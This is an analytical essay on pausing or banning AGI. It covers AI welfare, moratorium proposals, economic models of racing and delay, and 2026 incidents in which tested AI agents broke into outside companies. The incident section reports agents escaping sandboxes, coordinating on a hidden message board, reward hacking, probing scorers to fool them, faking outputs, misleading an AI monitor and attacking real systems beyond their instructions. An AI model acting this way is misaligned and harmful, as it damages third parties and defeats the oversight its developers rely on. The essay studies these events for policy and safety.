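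A developer can shut down a model, keep its weights and run it again years later. If the restarted system is the same individual, this is more like a long sleep than death. A developer who is unsure whether a system has interests can therefore avoid some possible harm by storing the weights, which need not make the system more dangerous. Deleting every copy looks more like death, so it would need a stronger justification.

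Nobody has a reliable test for whether a system has any welfare to protect. Anthropic's model Claude sometimes reports feeling lonely between conversations. Long, who discussed these reports with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, takes such claims seriously but sees reasons to doubt them. One reason is that Claude learned to write from human text, in which people often describe loneliness, so it would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. *AI Welfare* reports forecasts, based on judgement rather than measurement, that put the chance of conscious AI at 4.5% or more in 2025 and at 50% by 2050.

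*Understand, align, cooperate* calls the choice between AI safety and AI welfare a false one because many of the best measures protect both people and AI systems, though it acknowledges some genuine tensions. For example, learning to read a system's goals from its internal workings would help developers detect both a plan to escape and signs of distress. A well-aligned system would also need less confinement. But a developer could achieve that alignment by creating a system that has interests and is content to serve, which some people would also object to.

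Letting AI systems take control might not protect their welfare. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* discusses a conversation with Rob Wiblin in which the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power might care no more about other AI systems than it did about people.

Even if an AGI has interests, confining it could be justified. Governments quarantine people with dangerous infections, although the patients have done nothing wrong, because the threat to others is serious. They also owe those patients decent conditions and release as soon as it is safe. A developer would have similar duties towards a confined AGI that might have welfare. But unlike a government imposing quarantine, a developer who knowingly builds a being that it will have to lock up is responsible for both the threat and the confinement, and could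 have avoided them by not building the system.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, published in 2021, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted further research to refine the proposal, which could lead to an earlier repeal, an extension, or more precise rules about which kinds of conscious experience, if any, people may create.

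Metzinger fears that people will create machines that suffer, whereas most containment researchers fear what AI might do to people. Developers can copy software easily, so a single mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale before anyone recognised it. Our treatment of animals makes this fear more plausible. As Salib and Goldstein note, factory farming is legal and common even though many animals can suffer, and people have seldom granted rights out of kindness when doing so went against their own interests.

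The two concerns support different rules. Metzinger's moratorium would stop work on a harmless program that might be able to feel pain, but would allow a superintelligence if developers could be confident that it felt nothing. A safety ban would allow the harmless program and stop the superintelligence. A country that wanted to prevent both dangers would need two rules. A compute threshold would be a particularly crude way to enforce Metzinger's moratorium, because nobody knows how much computation consciousness requires, if computation can produce it at all.

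The phrase "knowingly risks" is also hard to apply while scientists disagree about what consciousness is. Salib and Goldstein list theories based on the flow of information in the mind, quantum effects in the brain and the body's relation to the world, as well as the view that consciousness is an illusion. Current AI research runs no risk of creating consciousness under some of these theories, but much of it might under others. A regulator could therefore stop most advanced AI research or almost none of it, depending on how strict it was.

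Another objection is that conscious machines might have very good lives, and a moratorium would prevent those lives too. Metzinger can reply that nobody is worse off for never having existed, whereas a suffering machine would have grounds for complaint. Many people find this asymmetry convincing, although philosophers dispute it. The asymmetry supports waiting until developers can tell a good artificial life from a bad one.

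### Freedom of research

A ban on AGI would stop scientists from doing research they consider valuable, and governments have often misjudged which knowledge is dangerous. Defenders of free inquiry should therefore want a strong reason for the restriction. But freedom of research does not include a right to endanger others. Medical researchers need their subjects' consent, and universities require biologists to handle deadly viruses in secure laboratories.

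How much freedom a ban would take away depends on what it prohibits. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict a few very expensive projects, most of them run by companies, but leave people free to study the theory of intelligence, publish papers and experiment with small models. Metzinger's proposal restricts inquiry more directly, because it prohibits research according to the kind of mind the research might create.

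A limited ban might expand, however. If a discovery made training much cheaper, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear, governments could be tempted to stop scientists from publishing such work. Censoring ideas in this way would be much harder to defend than capping the size of a data centre.

### Surveillance and concentration of power

Somebody has to check that people obey a ban. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) considers an extreme case, in which a technology allows small groups to destroy civilisation. Bostrom argued that preventing this might require extremely effective policing, and he imagined everyone wearing a device that recorded what they did. A ban on AGI would not need such surveillance today, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could monitor data centres and chip factories instead of private citizens.

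If small companies or private individuals became able to afford the computing power needed for AGI, the government would have to watch many more people or accept that some of them would break the rules. The surveillance objection is therefore much weaker against a pause of a few years than against a permanent ban.

Enforcement could also concentrate power. Aguirre, for example, would enforce his caps on computing power partly through security features built into AI chips. A government that could disable chips remotely would have great power over every business that depended on them, and could use that power against its critics. Independent courts and shared control between several countries would reduce the danger but not remove it.

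A more immediate problem is that exemptions could give a few people the control over AGI that a ban was intended to prevent. If a ban exempted military research, the most dangerous systems would belong to armed forces, which often work in secret. If it stopped new models but allowed existing ones, the companies already ahead would face less competition. Rules that apply to everyone would avoid this, but powerful governments may refuse to join unless they get an exemption.

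Aguirre uses the concentration of power as an argument for a ban. He expects a few companies to dominate the economy and says they might take over governments or be taken over by them. He adds that everyone in the race believes they would be the best steward of the power it brings. If he is right, both a badly designed ban and unrestricted development could leave a small group with far too much power. The objection then applies mainly to exemptions and secret enforcement, and less to restricting AGI itself.

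### Fairness to poorer countries

Rich countries own most of the leading models and data centres. If they stopped AI development now, they could keep their advantages, while countries that started late would lose a chance to catch up. The loss could be especially large where doctors and teachers are scarce, because an AI system that gives competent medical advice helps most when people would otherwise get none.

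This is a serious objection to a pause on all advanced AI. It is much weaker against a ban limited to AGI or superintelligence, which would leave countries free to use and improve more specialised systems. Aguirre also calls for ways to distribute the gains from these systems more broadly. But if they can do less than he expects, poorer countries would bear much of the harm.

AGI might also help these countries less than the objection assumes. Aguirre writes that companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. A country that depends on inexpensive labour could lose its main source of income, and the profits might go to companies abroad. Its people would also share the risk of a catastrophe but have very little influence over the companies that could cause it.

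Fairness does not clearly favour either building AGI or banning it, but it does give poorer countries a strong claim to take part in the decision and to receive something in return if they agree to a ban. Such an agreement would be fairer if it gave them access to existing models, computing power for medicine and education, and a vote on when the ban should end.

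## Models of racing and of the cost of delay

Delaying AGI reduces danger only if people use the time to make it safer, and it also postpones any benefits AGI would bring. Economists and game theorists have built simple mathematical models of this trade-off. Some estimate how long society could delay AGI before the losses outweighed the gain in safety. Others explain why a developer that fears a catastrophe may still refuse to slow down.

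### Why competing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

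A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

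With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half. The model's rules then produce these illustrative payoffs:

| Choices | Team A's payoff | Team B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose complete safety | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| A cuts its safety to 0.9, B does not | 0.54 | 0.41 | 6% |
| Both choose 0.5 (equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Both teams would be twice as well off under complete safety as they are in equilibrium, but either team would be at a disadvantage if it chose complete safety alone. If B is completely safe, A gains by being slightly less safe. B then has a reason to reduce its own safety, and both teams continue until the chance of disaster reaches 50%.

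An enforceable agreement would change this by making cheating unprofitable. A team that breaks an agreement on complete safety can gain at most about 0.04, so a small penalty would deter it if inspectors always caught cheats. If they caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. The model does not address how reliably anyone could inspect AI developers.

Less rivalry would also help. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, both teams would choose complete safety without any agreement. If enmity stayed at 1, adding a third team would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest directing research towards technical approaches in which cutting precautions brings little advantage.

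A more surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

### When rivals might slow down on their own

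In that model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what the others do. Real companies watch one another for years and can change pace at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to an all-out race. Safety research advances at its own fixed speed. When the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may grow as the gap widens.

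The result depends on how large the danger is. If it is small, the firms race. If it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without a government or a contract, because each would lose too much in a disaster. In between, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that case, a credible public commitment might be enough to move both firms from racing to a safe pace, since neither would then want to break it.

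The firms in this model count a disaster only as a threat to their own profits. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep pace with safety research. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety, two evenly matched firms would both do better by keeping pace only if the chance of disaster exceeded 5% a year. At 3% a year they would prefer to race, although a disaster would then be more likely than not within 25 years. The public would bear most of the harm and get little of the profit, so it could reasonably want a slower pace than the firms would agree between themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would keep pace more readily if they took social losses into account.

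Their conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because knowing a rival's position is dangerous when teams can use it only to decide how much risk to take, but helpful when they can use it to reward restraint. Inspections are therefore likely to work better as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

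The model also shows why a pause might not make AI safe immediately. If existing systems are already ahead of safety research, they remain dangerous until the research catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race directly, with two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. It acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. The assumption of identical players also matters, because a country that is behind may have less to lose from a pause, or more to gain from secretly breaking one. The subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, stating that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

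A company without rivals might still rush to build AGI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into competition with rivals, the danger that falls on others, and the discounting of later gains. An agreement among companies could end that competition, but each would still discount the future and ignore much of the harm to outsiders. Individuals may be impatient too. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, presumably because they might not live to see a later, safer launch.

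### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a single well-meaning government should accept in exchange for faster economic growth if it controlled all AI development. He assumes that advanced AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the US historically, but that each year of use would carry a small risk of killing everyone.

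The government should keep using AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives AI puts at risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their average annual consumption of $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, growth of 10% is ten times the risk, and AI is worth using until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, growth is only five times the risk. Since people already value a year of life at six times their consumption, the government should not use AI at all.

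At a risk of 1%, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The government should then use AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. The government should then stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.

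Jones also considers a single, immediate gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

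If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies taking only a small risk with AI, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives through better medicine justify a much larger risk. Halving mortality would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and a person can weigh those extra years directly against the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI has no effect on mortality, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

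These percentages compare using AI now with never using it. They are relevant to a permanent ban but not to a delay, because later generations would still get the longer lives after a delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, and that his models leave out this possibility. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results and said that the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

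Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think a 10% chance of extinction is much worse, and would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harms short of extinction, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

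Each year without a disaster gives society more reason to think that none is coming, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. Adoption should usually be slow at first and speed up only when people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less.

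Suppose a sector could produce 50% more with the new technology, a disaster would cause damage worth twice this output, and half of adopters could not switch back. Suppose also that society discounts the future at 5% a year, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and a disaster, if one is coming, has a 10% chance of arriving each year. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the sector should wait until the probability that a disaster is coming falls below about 9%. If it improves by 4% a year, the threshold is about 5%.

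An important assumption in the model favours delay. Society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, so it loses no information by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people mostly discover problems through use, as Agar expects, they would learn much less during a long delay.

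In the model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. This delays adoption only in those sectors and does not require stopping AI research. The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That may be right for harms that a company can survive and a court can measure, but liability cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would leave no court to enforce it.

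### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Nick Bostrom, who argued for delay in 2014, examines the harm it would do in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping their annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

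In his models of delay, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year. Waiting is worthwhile while the fall in the risk of catastrophe saves more life than people lose by dying before the launch. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays, without any discounting of the future:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
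|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

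The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which he uses to get a life expectancy of 40 years. At that rate about 200 million people would die next year, but the real number is about 60 million, or 0.75%, because most people now alive are still far from old age. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a delay of eight months and a launch at a risk of about 19%. With a 0.75% death rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years and a launch at a risk of 6%. The second delay is somewhat too long, since people now alive would die at a rising rate as they aged, but the first is much too short.

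Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers would learn fastest once they had a finished AGI to study, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would be a reason not to stop frontier research today, and in some cases even to speed it up.

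Bostrom's argument works only if developers can safely contain a finished AGI while they study it. His model attributes catastrophe to the launch and so includes no separate risk that the system escapes during testing, although one version doubles ordinary mortality in this period. If Cohen and colleagues are right that nobody could safely test some agents, the months that Bostrom considers most useful would also be among the most dangerous.

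Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less careful countries or to armed forces, or become permanent by default. Chips and algorithms might also improve during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause for extra precautions while it is ahead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Race models suggest that a developer with a small lead would have little time for this.

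Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The models generally favour earlier launches than most advocates of a ban would accept, but Bostrom does not present them as a complete case for any policy. He leaves out future generations, and in the online version he says that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors.

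### A break-even calculation

Suppose that safe AGI would prevent every death and that an AGI catastrophe would kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, so a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that AGI could have prevented. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9% but not to 9.5%.

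The break-even point falls if the risk is very high, because many of the people whom an earlier AGI would have saved from disease would then die in the catastrophe. At a 50% risk it is about 0.4 points. The other assumptions can move it much further. All the figures below are illustrative, and each row changes one thing:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents every death, catastrophe kills everyone | 0.75 points |
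| AGI prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| Catastrophe kills only half of people | 1.5 points |
| People saved by AGI gain 10 years each, and people killed in a catastrophe lose 40 | 0.19 points |
| 100 billion future lives also count | 0.06 points |
| AGI would also end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.85 points |

The row on years of life is for an AGI that cures diseases but does not stop ageing. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, so cures would give them relatively little extra time, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children. If AGI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old and a child would both lose a very long life by dying too soon, and the figure would return to 0.75 points.

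Future generations make the largest difference, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a year's delay would harm them very little. The more weight they are given, the closer the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay gets to zero, unless AGI would also protect humanity from other causes of extinction. In that case, the required reduction can't fall below the yearly risk that AGI would remove. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree about the danger of AI and differ only on whether preventing future lives is a loss comparable to killing people.

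The same arithmetic limits how long a delay can be worthwhile for people now alive. If the risk is 10%, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, even a delay that removed all the risk would stop being worthwhile for them after about 13 years. A permanent ban is much harder to defend on this basis than a pause of a few years, unless AGI would bring only small medical benefits, the risk is very high, or the calculation includes future people.

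### Where the risk figures come from

Official statistics give the number of deaths, but nobody has measured the risk of catastrophe or how much a year of research reduces it. Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". In his simple model with γ at 1, humanity should use advanced AI for 40 years if the risk is 1%, and not at all if it is 2%. Bostrom's rates of safety progress are also assumptions, and he includes some that he thinks may be unrealistic. A survey of researchers can provide a number for such models, but that number is still a judgement.

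A government that must act without reliable figures could let the length of a delay depend on evidence. Bostrom models this with repeated safety tests, in which a system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. In one scenario, where AGI arrives after five years, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, the tests shorten the wait because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. But the benefit depends on dangerous systems failing the tests more often than safe ones, and a dangerous system that could recognise a test might pass all of them.

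## Incidents and voluntary pauses at AI companies in 2026

Bostrom's late pause would require developers to hold a finished AGI securely and be willing to stop. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all found that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic then halted some of their training. None of these cases was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, because the companies could still end the runs.

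The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to attack a practice target to learn how dangerous the model could be. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without many of the safeguards in their released products, which would have hidden what the models could do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tested its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. One internal service could go online to fetch software the agents needed.

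On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on that service, and on 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but when heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down on 4 July, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

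OpenAI then asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and one of them summarises the findings under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the evaluation, but they had also read a paper about it and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many tried to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

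This search led to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents joined an attack on it and obtained credentials, some private data and control of company servers. They gained nothing in the evaluation, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some agents left when they saw what the others were doing, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, but went ahead after another posted "GO".

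Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

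OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and began building more isolated sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Tests that left the internet open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

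Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company while looking for a fictional one with the same name. It did this in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real.

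The earliest of these runs took place in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

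Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief and that their behaviour was reckless. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued attacking in most of its reruns. METR has agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

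Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Meta said much less about its case. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model internet access, and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. People familiar with the matter identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox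 error*, called the statement "very brief and vague", and it gives no indication of how long the breach went unnoticed.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other cases, it found credentials in public online repositories. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July and says it has fixed all known issues on its side. The Wall Street Journal made the Google case public in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped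 itself each time. However, the model stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems.

### What the failures mean for more capable systems

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got online because tests were misconfigured. Since no working barrier stood in the way, these cases are weak evidence about whether a good container could hold a more capable system. They are better evidence about how reliably people run containers. The three rival companies relied on the same contractor, and none of them noticed the open connection for weeks or months. Anthropic now wants its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, and to instruct a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no connection. Both measures take little effort, but the same mistake would be more dangerous with a more capable model, which could do more with an open connection.

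The OpenAI case is better evidence that barriers fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, much as Babcock and colleagues had feared. OpenAI had also kept a service with a route to the internet so that agents could install software. A sandbox without that service would have been safer but less useful. The case shows that systems well short of superintelligence can defeat the kind of confinement a leading company uses, though it does not show that stricter confinement would have failed too.

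Monitoring AI agents looks more promising than trying to confine them. OpenAI had not used its monitors that check written reasoning in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident.

Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor, itself an AI system, that the environment was simulated. A more capable model might produce more persuasive reasoning, whether or not it was trying to deceive. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

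OpenAI's main explanation for the models' attacks on real organisations is reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing the task as intended. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also reinforced attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system, which became more common over a training run that helped produce the research model. Babcock and colleagues' imagined Super Mario player broke out of its game for much the same reason.

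Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Before this training, it misbehaved less. Developers can therefore probably reduce this behavior by removing flawed tasks from training, which partly supports Agar's view that they can correct AI systems as they go. But Agar also expected early failures to be easy to notice, whereas OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for ten weeks before the company understood what was happening.

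The cases provide less evidence about Cohen and colleagues' fear that a capable planner would behave well until it had a real chance of success. The agents often misbehaved in plain view, and METR and Redwood found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs an agent had deliberately faked. These fakes were easy to spot and seem to have been tests of the method. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last, and a system better at faking its records might give no such warning.

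### Why the cases do not give a rate

A list of incidents is a numerator without a denominator. Anthropic published more figures than the other companies, but they still produce wildly different rates:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful runs among those in the first review | 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| Harmful runs among all transcripts in the wider search | 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million |
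| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the test | About 80% |
| The same for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The wider search included much work unrelated to hacking, while Anthropic designed the simulation so that a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted targets. Before every harmful action, these models wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the percentages might not mean that newer models are safer. None of the figures measures the chance that a more capable model would escape from a properly sealed container.

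By OpenAI's figures, 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. That rate is hard to interpret because the agents shared discoveries and influenced one another, which makes this closer to one failure with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures. The 1,200 also includes only agents that used the message board.

Nobody can rank the companies by counting their incidents, because the count depends on how hard each company looked and how much it published. A company with no known incidents may not have searched for them. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

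The terms of an independent investigation limit how much it can help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the earlier message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies address the cause. The Decoder notes that METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

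### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work several times in 2026:

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Too many flawed training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Fix and recertify each flawed environment |
| Anthropic, from July | Its models' break-ins | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | New monitoring and stricter isolation |
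| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Better security and more evidence of alignment |
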